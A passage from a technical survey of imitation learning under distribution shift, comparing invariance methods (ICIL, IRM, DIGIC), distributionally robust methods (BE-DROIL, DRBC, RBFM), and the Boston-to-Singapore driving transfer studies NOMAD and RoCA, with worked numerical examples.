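It is less clear how severe this test was. A yes-or-no feature that matches the action only 10% of the time is a strong clue, because its opposite is right 90% of the time. In the test environment, the opposite would be right only 20% of the time. Behaviour cloning still reached 78.3% there, so it can't have relied mainly on the added features. The published comparison also doesn't include a policy trained without these features, whose accuracy would have indicated how much there was to recover.

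More importantly, the shortcuts were synthetic features added to three environments from the same database. The environments were built to differ only in these features, as ICIL assumes, whereas two real hospitals would also differ in their patients, equipment and treatment habits. Bica and colleagues give no bound on the error in a new environment and leave that to future work. They note that the method needs at least two training environments in which the irrelevant features differ.

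### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a more general criterion, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for ordinary prediction problems. IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that a single rule $w$ on top of it is the best possible rule in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}.$$

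The lamp fails this condition. When it indicates braking, the right probability of braking is 95% in the first town and 90% in the second, so no single rule based on the lamp is best in both. When the road view indicates braking, the right probability is 85% in both towns.

Solving the problem exactly is difficult, because each constraint is itself an optimisation. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalises any environment in which changing $w$ slightly would reduce the loss:

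$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{train}}}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The earlier example with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$ shows how the penalty works. For the rule $\hat Y=0.96X_2$, the derivative of the squared loss with respect to $w$ is about 0.31 in one training environment and −1.23 in the other, so a smaller output would reduce the loss in the first and a larger one would reduce it in the second. For $\hat Y=X_1$, both derivatives are zero, even though the noise in $Y$ differs between the environments. With squared loss, IRM therefore does not penalise the differences in noise that mislead bounded extrapolation. The penalty is also zero for $\hat Y=0$, so the ordinary loss has to rule it out.

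On the coloured digits, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for average-loss training. A model trained on grey images, which could not use colour, reached 73.0%.

IRM did much worse in imitation learning. Bica and colleagues added its penalty to four offline methods and found that it generally didn't improve performance and made training less stable. On the ventilator task, it raised the accuracy of behaviour cloning from 78.3% to 79.1% but made the other three methods less accurate, in one case lowering accuracy from 79.4% to 76.6%. Bica and colleagues suggest that IRM is poorly suited to sequential problems because it ignores how each action affects later situations.

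In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) had more success applying the penalty to GAIL's discriminator instead of the policy. In their version with a modern reinforcement learning algorithm, the average score of a simulated four-legged robot rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. For a hopping robot, the gain was well within the spread of the results, and results on a simple navigation task were mixed. This is a partial answer to the negative findings, since the learner had to interact with the environment and was not tested in new ones.

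### How many environments are enough

With few training environments, a combination of shortcuts can look exactly like a shared feature. Suppose a car has a lamp and a sound that both respond to the brake pedal. The lamp agrees with the expert 95% of the time in town 1 and 90% in town 2, while the sound agrees 90% of the time in town 1 and 95% in town 2. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that braking and driving on are equally common. Neither signal passes IRM's test alone, but the number of signals that indicate braking has the same relationship to the expert's action in both towns. The expert brakes 99.4% of the time when both signals indicate braking and half the time when only one does.

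The number of signals that indicate braking therefore has the same relation to the expert's action in both towns. IRM would select a policy that acts on this number and guesses when the signals disagree, because that policy is right 92.5% of the time, compared with 85% for the road policy. But in a town where both signals agree with the expert only 10% of the time, the selected policy is right 10% of the time.

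Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that IRM finds the best predictor based on the shared features if there are more training environments than environment-specific features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environment-specific features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the best predictor based on the shared features. Both results assume unlimited data from each environment, normally distributed features and observations that mix those features linearly. In the example with two signals, two towns are therefore too few. Datasets of camera images probably also have too few environments, since Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environment-specific features than environments.

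Arjovsky and colleagues had derived a different condition for linear problems. It requires roughly $d-k+d/k$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of observed variables and $k$ is the number of independent combinations of them that the representation keeps. With ten variables, that is 13 environments for $k=2$ and 7 for $k=5$. They call this pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

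The problem is worse for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the right predictor on the training distribution. In environments far enough from the training data, it acts like the average-loss solution on nearly every example, and its accuracy is close to zero where the shortcuts are reversed. The penalty is computed only on training data, so it can't constrain the model elsewhere. The construction proves that bad solutions exist, though training may not find them. Even so, a small penalty is not evidence that the policy is safe in a very different town.

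### One environment, or no labels

Comparing environments also can't expose a shortcut that is equally reliable in all of them. *DIGIC* (Chen, Liang and Lin, 2024) instead looks for the causes of the expert's action within a single environment. Suppose red and green lights are equally common, and a driver stops at 95% of red lights and 5% of green ones. A pedestrian crossing beeps during 90% of red lights and 10% of green ones. The driver stops 86% of the time with a beep and 14% of the time without one. Among red lights, however, the driver stops 95% of the time whether or not there is a beep. The beep adds no information once the colour is known, so it is not a direct cause.

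DIGIC applies this reasoning to all the features at once. It estimates which features remain linked to the action after accounting for the others, masks those that don't, and trains a policy on what is left by ordinary behavioural cloning. For some sets of variables, the inverse covariance matrix has a zero wherever two variables have no such link, and DIGIC uses a neural network to construct variables meant to have this property.

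Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy matches the expert in every environment covered by their assumptions, if the method correctly identifies the direct causes. One assumption is that the training data include every value of those causes that occurs in the new environment. Another, called faithfulness, is that no two features are independent only because separate effects cancel. The features must also precede the action. If a brake lamp responds to the pedal before the camera takes the picture, the method will treat the lamp as a cause of braking.

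On six control tasks with the same kind of altered copies that Bica and colleagues used, DIGIC generally outperformed behaviour cloning in a shifted environment. But it identified only 6 of the 16 copies as irrelevant, and none in three of the tasks. This is expected because a variable and a fixed multiple of it contain the same information within one environment, so no test of independence can show which one the expert used. Comparing environments can show this because the multiple changes between them. In two further tasks with a shortcut that was the same in every training environment, IRM did about as well as behaviour cloning, while a combination of IRM and DIGIC did best.

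Other methods use recordings from several environments but don't need labels showing which environment each recording came from. *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* (Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues, 2024) splits each observation into a state and a noise part. The method then searches for the small change in the noise that most alters the estimated state, and penalises that alteration. In simulated tasks with synthetic distractions, it transferred better to new environments than methods that used labels. But it builds on GAIL, so the learner has to practise in the environments.

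| Method | Environments in training | Labels needed | Learner acts | How the method recognises shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICIL | At least two | Yes | No | They don't reveal the environment |
| IRM | Several, often many | Yes | No | The same rule is best in every environment |
| DIGIC | One | No | No | They predict the action even when all other features are known |
| Jabri and colleagues | Five in the tests | No | Yes | Altering the noise doesn't change them |

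Without environment labels or further assumptions, a learner cannot tell which features are stable across environments. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) shows why with a small example, restated here for driving. Feature A is wrong 20% of the time in both towns, while feature B is wrong 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In an equal pool of the two towns, both features are wrong 20% of the time. The same pool could have come from two towns in which B's error rate was constant and A's varied. *ZIN* (2022) gives a similar construction and concludes that any learner must fail on one of the two possibilities. A company that pools its recordings should therefore note where each one came from.

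### Does any of this beat average-loss training?

For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed suite to compare such methods under equal conditions. They trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image datasets, holding out one environment for testing each time. They chose each method's settings in three ways: with held-out data from the training environments, by leaving out one training environment at a time, and with data from the test environment. The table gives average accuracy for six of the methods. CORAL, MMD and DANN all push the features towards the same distribution in every environment. DANN, like ICIL, does so with an environment classifier.

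| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen by leaving one out | Settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

No method beat average-loss training by more than one percentage point, and group DRO did worse than average-loss training under all three procedures. In the first column, most of the shortfall of both group DRO and IRM comes from one dataset, DomainNet. Averaged over the other six datasets, all three methods are within half a point of one another.

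IRM clearly beat average-loss training only on the coloured digits, and only when the settings were chosen on the test environment (70.2% against 58.5%). When the settings were chosen on the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and average-loss training scored 52.0%.

One reply is that six of the seven datasets contain few shortcuts of the kind these methods target. In one of the six, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a picture of a dog is labelled "dog" in all four. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that the relation between image and label changes only in the dataset of coloured digits. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky and colleagues had already argued that average-loss training should do well when people label the images, because people in every environment judge an image in much the same way.

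This argument also applies to much of imitation learning. If the expert acts only on the shared state and the observation determines that state, then the whole observation also predicts the action in the same way in every environment where it occurs. Behaviour cloning would then learn the right rule if the recordings were numerous and varied enough. Restricting the policy to shared features should matter most when recordings are scarce, or when a recorded feature reflects the action itself, as a brake lamp does by lighting up when the driver brakes.

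Another explanation is that the penalties interfere with learning. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that they raise the training loss so much that performance suffers everywhere. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models that already minimise the training loss. This may help with images, but not with the brake lamp, because the road policy has a higher training loss than the lamp policy and so this method could never select it.

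More recent results are much the same. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports accuracies of 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for average-loss training on the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Two newer methods, Fishr and SAGM, reached 85.5% and 86.4%. But average-loss training reached 85.7% on the same dataset in the 2020 comparison, so careful tuning can matter as much as the choice of method.

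*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method beat average-loss training on every real dataset tested, but the settings were chosen using the test environment. Gains may also shrink when other researchers repeat an experiment. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran the IB-ERM method on wildlife photographs and obtained 50.3%, compared with 56.4% originally. In the same rerun, average-loss training scored 49.0%, and it beat IB-ERM by 1.5 points on a second dataset. All these results are for image classification, so they are only indirect evidence about policies.

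Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that each method assumes a particular kind of invariance, that nobody can test this assumption beforehand, and that performance depends on whether the assumption suits the problem. They do not claim that average-loss training is unbeatable. The safest course for an engineer is to use average-loss training by default and adopt a shared-feature method only if it does better in held-out towns that differ from the rest in the expected way.

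### When equal frequencies are the wrong aim

A more specific weakness of ICIL's classifier term is that it pushes the estimated state towards the same distribution in every environment, even though useful features are often more common in some environments than in others. Suppose that pedestrians are in the road in 10% of situations in town A and 40% in town B, and that the expert brakes exactly when they are. If the policy's input reveals whether there are pedestrians, a classifier can use it to guess the town. To make the towns indistinguishable to the classifier, the encoder has to remove some of the information that the policy needs to brake when the expert does.

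If the policy's input has the same distribution in both towns, the policy brakes equally often in both, say in a share $b$ of situations. Its error rate is then at least $|b-0.10|$ in A and $|b-0.40|$ in B. The best compromise, $b=0.25$, still leaves an error rate of at least 15% in each town. A policy that used information about pedestrians would make no mistakes in either. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the same problem for classification methods that match feature distributions. ICIL penalises differences in distribution but still allows them, so its other losses can preserve some of this information, though doing so increases the penalty.

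A common fix is to match the distributions separately for each action, so that situations where the expert brakes in one environment are compared only with situations where the expert brakes in another. This works in the pedestrian example because the expert brakes only for pedestrians, but it fails when there are several reasons to brake. If pedestrians account for a fifth of braking in one town and half in the other, with red lights accounting for the rest, the distributions still differ. IRM avoids this problem because it compares how the expert responds to a feature, not how common the feature is. The expert brakes for pedestrians in both towns, so IRM does not require the policy to ignore them.

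Sometimes a policy needs information about its environment, for example to keep to the correct side of the road. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) considers cases in which the right answer to the same input depends on the environment, and adds information about the environment to the model's input. For the four styles of picture, this can be a short text such as "a pencil sketch". Adding it improved accuracy in most transfers to a new style, though hardly at all for the largest models. The method requires a description of the new environment, which a driving company would often have, since it can look up which side of the road people drive on before its first car arrives in a city.

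## Worst cases over conditions missing from the recordings

To train a policy for a town with icier roads than any in the recordings, an engineer can construct a set of unrecorded environments and minimise the worst loss over that set. Restricting the policy to shared features does not prepare it for such roads, and mixtures of the recorded towns do not include them.

Let $T^\circ(s'\mid s,a)$ be the nominal dynamics, the ones behind the recordings, with $s'$ as the situation that follows. An uncertainty set contains all dynamics within a stated distance of these:

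$$\mathcal{U}(\rho)=\big\{T:\ \mathrm{TV}\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T^\circ(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a\big\}.$$

The number $\rho$ is the radius of the set. If a policy's highest loss over the set is $V$, its loss is at most $V$ in every environment that has dynamics from the set and otherwise matches the recorded one. This bound is not guaranteed to hold in environments outside the set.

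Suppose a car braking at a certain bend skids 5% of the time in the recordings. A policy has an average loss of 0.1 after a normal stop and 2.0 after a skid, which gives 0.195 overall. A radius of 0.10 allows skids up to 15% of the time, so the worst-case loss is 0.385. The policy's loss is 0.328 in a town with 12% skids, which lies inside the set, and 0.86 in an icy town with 40% skids, which lies outside it.

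The engineer can calculate 0.385 without visiting an icier town by giving each recorded skid a weight of 3 and each normal stop a weight of about 0.89. This raises the share of skids from 5% to 15%. It works only if the recordings contain some skids, because reweighting can't add events that were never recorded.

### From unknown dynamics to weighted recordings

Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, extend this reweighting to whole trajectories. Their method, BE-DROIL, learns from an expert in a single environment, with no further interaction. The objective is

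$$\min_\pi\ \max_{T\in\mathcal{U}(\rho)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_T}\big[L_\pi(s)\big],$$

where $L_\pi(s)$ is the policy's imitation loss in situation $s$, and $d_T$ is the distribution of situations the expert would meet under dynamics $T$. Later situations count for less: step $t$ of a run has a weight proportional to $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma=0.99$ in the experiments.

Nobody can sample from $d_T$, because nobody has recorded the expert under other dynamics. The method gets around this in four steps:

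1. Replace the dynamics with frequencies. Let $d(s,a,s')$ be the share of all transitions that go from $s$ through action $a$ to $s'$. If the dynamics change by at most $\rho$, these shares change by at most $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ in total variation. The method searches over all shares within this distance, which can only raise the worst case.
2. Require the shares to be consistent. A car cannot spend more time in the ditch unless it leaves the road more often. The balance equation expresses this, with $\mu$ as the distribution of starting situations and $\pi_E$ as the expert's policy:
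$$\sum_{s'}d(s,a,s')=\pi_E(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a}d(\tilde s,\tilde a,s)\Big].$$
The unknown $T$ does not appear, because each triple already includes the situation that followed.
3. Express the new shares as weights $w(s,a,s')$ on the recorded transitions. For a fixed policy, the worst weights have a formula:
$$w=\max\!\Big(0,\ (f')^{-1}\big(e/\tau\big)\Big),\qquad e=L_\pi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]-Q(s,a).$$
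Here $f$ defines the distance between the new and recorded shares, $\tau$ is a price for moving away from the recordings, and $Q$ is a learned function that enforces the balance equation.
4. Update $Q$ and $\tau$, train the policy on the weighted loss, and repeat.

$Q$ works much like a forecast of future imitation loss, so $e$ is large when a transition turns out worse than forecast. With the smoothed total variation that Agrawal and colleagues use, a transition keeps a weight of 1 when $e/\tau=0$, gets about 2.1 when $e/\tau=0.4$, and gets zero when $e/\tau=-0.4$.

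The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100 here, so a radius of 0.002 per step allows the shares to change by up to 0.2. At a radius of 0.01 the limit is 1, the largest possible distance, so only the balance equation restricts the search.

### What the balance equation contributes

Without a restriction on the worst case, all the weight can end up on the single situation with the highest loss. To prevent this, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced a balance constraint in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*. They studied a different problem, in which the dynamics stayed the same but the recordings over- or under-represented some situations.

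They tested the idea in a small grid world with four rooms, varying how often the recordings showed a particular room. Averaged over the four rooms, ordinary cloning scored 89.9 and training against an unrestricted worst case scored 89.8. Limiting the distance from the recordings without the balance equation gave 90.1, and the worst case with the balance equation gave 94.9. But a control that favoured the easiest consistent distribution instead of the hardest scored 94.2, so most of the gain seems to come from requiring consistency rather than from pessimism.

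### Three assumptions and a test

BE-DROIL assumes that the expert would follow the same rule under all the dynamics in the set. A good driver brakes earlier in a heavily loaded van, for example, but the objective still compares the policy with someone driving an empty one. The weights also cover only changes in how often recorded transitions occur. The loss is measured in situations that the expert reaches, so the policy's own errors can still accumulate even if its worst-case loss is low.

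The limit on transitions matters most where the physics is deterministic, as in many simulators. Each situation and action then has exactly one successor, which no weighting can change. If the balance equation holds exactly, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary cloning. Slightly stronger gravity produces a slightly different successor. The total variation distance between the old and new transitions is then 1, so the new dynamics lie outside every set with a radius below 1.

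Agrawal and colleagues tested BE-DROIL on four simulated robots with physics of this kind, changing gravity, joint stiffness, damping, friction or motor range after training. They compared it with cloning and with DRBC, a 2023 method by Kishan Panaganti and colleagues that uses an uncertainty set but no balance equation. On three of the robots, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, BE-DROIL lost the least performance as the changes grew, while the cloned policies often fell over. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, it did best when the stiffness changed but did worse than DRBC under high damping and friction.

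The formal guarantee does not explain these useful results. They probably depend on the approximations in the practical algorithm. A neural network enforces the balance equation only roughly, and the algorithm treats every recorded situation as a possible starting point because the data contain so few real starting points (six for Walker2d).

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the HalfCheetah result to tuning. They used one configuration, chosen on Ant, for all four robots, whereas DRBC had a separate radius and learning rate for each robot. Preliminary adjustments to the radius and learning rate closed most of the gap.

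### Measuring distance in centimetres

A set based on the Wasserstein distance avoids the problem with small physical changes, because it counts moving a state by a centimetre as a change of a centimetre. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) puts such a set around each point of the expert's trajectory. Training searches for nearby states where the policy differs most from the expert and reduces the error there.

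The expert never visited those states, so the method estimates the expert's actions there by extrapolating from the recorded point. This requires the derivatives of the expert's policy, which describe how its action would change with a small change in the state. A planning algorithm can supply these derivatives, but a log of human driving does not contain them. The method also needs a model of the nominal dynamics.

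While the policy is in use, a separate controller estimates and counteracts disturbances. Under certain assumptions, this keeps the real system within some distance of its model, so engineers can partly enforce the radius. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* combined a learned policy with the same type of controller, but trained the policy without an uncertainty set.

The 2026 framework also adds a penalty when the predicted next state comes too close to a forbidden area. For $n$ straight boundaries, a radius $\rho$ and an accepted violation probability of $\delta$, the required margin is $\rho/\sqrt{\delta/n}$. With two boundaries and $\delta=0.1$, the margin is about 9 cm for a radius of 2 cm and about 22 cm for a radius of 5 cm.

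In the only test, a simulated drone had to copy an expert that flew in a circle touching the edges of the permitted area. Under disturbances, a policy trained without the new terms left that area even when the controller was running. The new policy turned inwards near the edges and followed the circle elsewhere. This is encouraging evidence of safety but not proof, because the safety term is a penalty in training and not a strict constraint.

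### Choosing a cautious policy at task time

Training a robust policy from scratch for every task is slow. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) starts instead from a behaviour foundation model, a network that has learned a large family of policies $\pi_z$ from unsupervised exploration. To imitate a new expert, the engineer leaves the network unchanged and searches only for the vector $z$ that selects a policy.

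The usual search minimises the average imitation loss on a few demonstrations, while the new methods minimise a worst case. RBFM-Light, the simpler one, lets a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability move to the recorded situation with the highest loss. If the loss is 0.1 in 90% of situations and 0.5 in the other 10%, the average is 0.14, but with $\varepsilon=0.2$ the worst case is $0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.5=0.22$. A single bad recording can therefore have a large influence. RBFM-Heavy adds the balance equation.

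| Method | Time to find a policy for one task |
|---|---|
| DRBC | 5 hours 23 minutes |
| BE-DROIL | 6 hours 10 minutes |
| Pretrained model, average loss | 1 minute |
| Pretrained model, RBFM-Light | 5 minutes |
| Pretrained model, RBFM-Heavy | 10 minutes |

These times exclude pretraining, which a model needs only once for all its tasks. On three simulated bodies and twelve tasks, both robust versions generally withstood changes in dynamics better than the average-loss version, and RBFM-Heavy did best. When the researchers increased a walking robot's mass by up to 100%, the robust versions also outperformed BE-DROIL and DRBC.

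Two features of the comparison favour the pretrained methods. A pretrained model generated the expert demonstrations, so such a model can easily represent the expert. The pretraining also used a million transitions from exploration in the nominal environment. With 100,000 transitions, no method was clearly better than the others. Simulated robots can explore freely, but a company with only logs of careful driving has no comparable data.

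### Earlier approaches with several experts or several models

In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) prepared a learner for unseen dynamics by sampling a few environments, such as ones with 50%, 100% and 150% of normal gravity, and using demonstrations from a different expert in each. At first the learner practised only under normal gravity and trained to imitate whichever expert it matched worst. This was more robust than imitating a single expert, but still unsatisfactory. In the final method, RIME, the learner practises in every sampled environment and compares its actions with those of all the experts.

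RIME has an advantage over the later offline methods because each expert can adapt to its own dynamics and the learner encounters the results of its own mistakes. However, it requires interaction and an expert for every sampled environment. DRBC and BE-DROIL removed both requirements, but they rely on the assumption that one expert's rule remains right when the dynamics change.

A different early approach takes the worst case over models of the expert. In robust imitative planning, which Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, developed for driving, several networks learn from the same recordings to estimate how likely an expert would be to follow a given plan. In an unfamiliar scene their estimates may differ. The car then follows the plan whose lowest estimate is highest, as in their example:

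| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lowest estimate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the example, planning with model 1 alone would select plan 1, and planning with model 2 alone would select plan 2. Both plans end in disaster. The pessimistic rule selects plan 3, which is safe. Averaging the three estimates would also select plan 3.

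Filos and colleagues trained on one simulated town and tested on types of road it did not contain. Their success rates correspond to these numbers of successful runs:

| How the car scores a plan | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) | All 160 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 52 | 28 | 10 | 90 |
| Most optimistic of several | 48 | 30 | 3 | 81 |
| Average of several | 59 | 39 | 19 | 117 |
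| Most pessimistic of several | 61 | 35 | 21 | 117 |

Using several models helped a lot, but taking the worst case across them worked only as well overall as averaging them. Even the best method failed on most roundabout runs. The models were all trained on data from the same town, so they can all rely on the same shortcut with high confidence, and their worst case gives no guarantee about any particular environment. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that is no longer offline, which gets help from a human driver when the models disagree and learns from the answer. It succeeded more often as it received more answers.

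### Choosing the radius

A larger radius covers more environments, but it can lead to a policy that does worse where nothing has changed. Suppose the engineer in the skidding example can choose between two policies. The original has a loss of 0.1 after a normal stop and 2.0 after a skid, while a more cautious one has losses of 0.25 and 0.8.

| Radius | Highest skid rate in the set | Worst-case loss, original policy | Worst-case loss, cautious policy |
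|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.195 | 0.278 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.290 | 0.305 |
| 0.10 | 15% | 0.385 | 0.333 |
| 0.35 | 40% | 0.860 | 0.470 |

The choice of policy changes at a radius of about 0.06. If the new town has 5% skids, as the recordings do, the cautious policy's loss is 0.08 higher than it needed to be. The rate of skids in the recordings doesn't depend on which town comes next, so more recordings would improve the estimate of that rate but wouldn't help choose the right radius.

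Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar measured this trade-off on a four-legged robot that had to jump from ground of varying softness. Small radii gave higher scores on the normal ground, but the scores fell sharply when the ground changed. With large radii, scores declined more gradually and were modestly lower on the normal ground. Of the five values they tested, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar judged 0.8 the best compromise and used it in all their experiments. But they chose it using tests under the changed conditions, which an engineer in the offline setting cannot run.

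Other work offers no general rule for choosing the radius. DRBC's radii ranged from 0.2 for Hopper to 0.6 for Ant, and Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose theirs empirically, because the theoretical value depends on the policy, which isn't known before training. Knowledge from outside the recordings is a better guide. For example, a manufacturer knows the heaviest load a van may carry, and weather records indicate how often a town's roads freeze. Differences between recorded towns also help, though the next town may differ by more.

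### Why a changed traffic rule falls outside

No radius is large enough to cover a change in what the expert should do. Suppose drivers in the recordings give way to cars from the right at unmarked junctions, while drivers in the new town give way to cars from the left. The cars, roads and view through the windscreen are the same in both places.

A policy that copies the recorded drivers perfectly has zero loss in every situation, so its worst-case loss is zero at any radius, even a radius of 1, which allows all possible dynamics. In the new town, the same policy makes the wrong choice every time a single car approaches from either side. This is because the new rule changes $\pi_E$, which the set keeps fixed while varying $T$.

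Part of the change is in the dynamics, since other cars will now pull out where they used to wait. An uncertainty set can make such encounters more common in training if the recordings contain some, but the policy will still learn to respond as the recorded drivers did.

The engineer could instead build a set of possible experts that covers both rules. But if the observation doesn't reveal which rule applies, the min-max policy can only guess, as on the unmarked road that could be in Boston or Singapore.

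## Measured transfer to new cities and new rooms

Moving a driving policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left, has become a standard test of transfer. Wang and colleagues cloned a policy from 3,200 recorded scenes in Boston and ran it in simulated scenes from Singapore. It reached its goal in 42% of them without further training (zero-shot). After further training on a map of Singapore, with no demonstrations from there, its success rate was about 90%.

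### From Boston to Singapore

The scenes came from nuPlan and lasted nine seconds each. A car succeeded if it came within two metres of its goal in that time, even if it clipped a kerb. The policy received the positions of nearby vehicles and the shape of the road as numbers, and no camera images, so differences in appearance played no part. In the main tests it also controlled every moving vehicle, so those tests did not measure how it responds to Singaporean drivers.

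| Policy | Success in Singapore | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Cloned from 3,200 Boston scenes | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Cloned from 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Recorded human drives, converted to the policy's list of actions | 88.3% | 0.806 |
| Boston policy after practice on the Singapore map (NOMAD) | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |

Realism measures how closely the simulated traffic matches recorded local traffic in speed, spacing and use of the road. NOMAD has a range of results because training produces a series of saved policies, some more successful and others more realistic.

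Even a policy cloned from Singapore's own recordings failed in 45% of scenes. The change of city therefore added about 13 percentage points to the Boston policy's failure rate, and most of that policy's failures have another cause. Wang and colleagues blame the small dataset and accumulating errors.

Their method, NOMAD, adapts the Boston policy in three steps:

1. Place simulated cars at random on segments of the Singapore map and give each one a goal further along its lane. Eight scenes per segment make 25,600 in total.
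2. Let copies of the policy control all the cars and learn from the results, which is called self-play. A car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
3. Penalise the policy for moving away from the Boston policy's action probabilities, so that it keeps a human style of driving unless the new roads require something else.

The practice took a billion steps of interaction, or 72 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

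To separate the effect of the map from that of the practice, Wang and colleagues gave the Boston policy the same kind of practice in Boston. It then did better in Singapore than the cloned policy but levelled off far below NOMAD. In a second control experiment, practice on the Singapore map without the Boston policy led to almost perfect success but less human-like motion. The policy therefore learned where to drive from the map and how people drive from the Boston recordings. Adding 3,200 human drives from Singapore to the training improved on NOMAD only modestly.

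The types of failure fit this explanation. With practice, the share of Singapore scenes in which the Boston policy left the road without reaching its goal fell from 36.0% to 0.9%. Failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%, and cases where the car simply ran out of time fell from 20.5% to 6.5%.

In the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, practice raised success from 36.7% to 86.4%. Without it, cars trained in Singapore kept to the left, and in one scene they met head-on. Training only on left-hand traffic does not require a policy to learn which way the lanes run. Practice also substantially improved transfer from Singapore to Pittsburgh.

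NOMAD did use some information from local recordings. Wang and colleagues estimated traffic density from Singapore logs and used the highest starting speed recorded on each map segment as a stand-in for the speed limit. A company could get both figures from public sources, and moderate errors in the density made little difference.

Another limit is that all of nuPlan's Singapore scenes come from one district, so the policy practised on the streets where it was later tested. The test is relevant to a company that has a map of its next city, but it is not evidence about unmapped streets. The practice traffic did differ from the test traffic, with simulated cars typically 124 metres from their nearest neighbour, compared with 27 metres in the recordings. Wang and colleagues also warn that a map may not show every parking area.

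### Cross-city tests with camera images

Two other studies used nuScenes, a dataset of camera recordings from Boston and Singapore. Both tested planners in open loop, meaning that a planner's decisions do not affect its later inputs. The planner predicts its path for the next three seconds, and the test compares this path with the human driver's and checks it for collisions.

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) trained planners in one city and tested them in the other. Their method builds a library of typical driving situations, each paired with a human trajectory. For a new scene, it combines the trajectories of the closest entries using a Gaussian process, which predicts by similarity to known examples. An ordinary planner then uses the combined trajectory as an extra training target. The table gives the average distance from the human path and the collision rate for a planner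 called SparseDrive-S.

| Training | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| First city only | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 1.014 m, 0.241% |
| First city only, with RoCA's extra target | 0.791 m, 0.154% | 0.886 m, 0.156% |
| Then adapted with unlabelled images from the new city | 0.711 m, 0.132% | 0.688 m, 0.115% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuned on human paths from the new city | 0.544 m, 0.114% | 0.671 m, 0.122% |
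| RoCA, then adapted with human paths from the new city | 0.492 m, 0.096% | 0.511 m, 0.104% |

Better training in the first city reduced the distance by about an eighth in both directions, and recordings from the new city reduced it by a third or more. With a weaker planner, VAD-T, the extra target reduced the collision rate in Singapore from 0.430% to 0.211%, but reduced the distance by only 5%. On the standard test, which mixes the two cities, it reduced VAD-T's distance by 16%. RoCA may therefore help mainly by improving the planner in general.

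Small amounts of local data helped less reliably. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the Boston data cut SparseDrive-S's distance there from 1.014 to 0.767 metres. Fine-tuning on the same share of the Singapore data cut the distance in Singapore only from 0.904 to 0.891 metres, and the collision rate rose slightly. When Yasarla and colleagues used RoCA both to choose the 5% with the most uncertain predictions and to adapt the planner, the Singapore distance fell to 0.673 metres.

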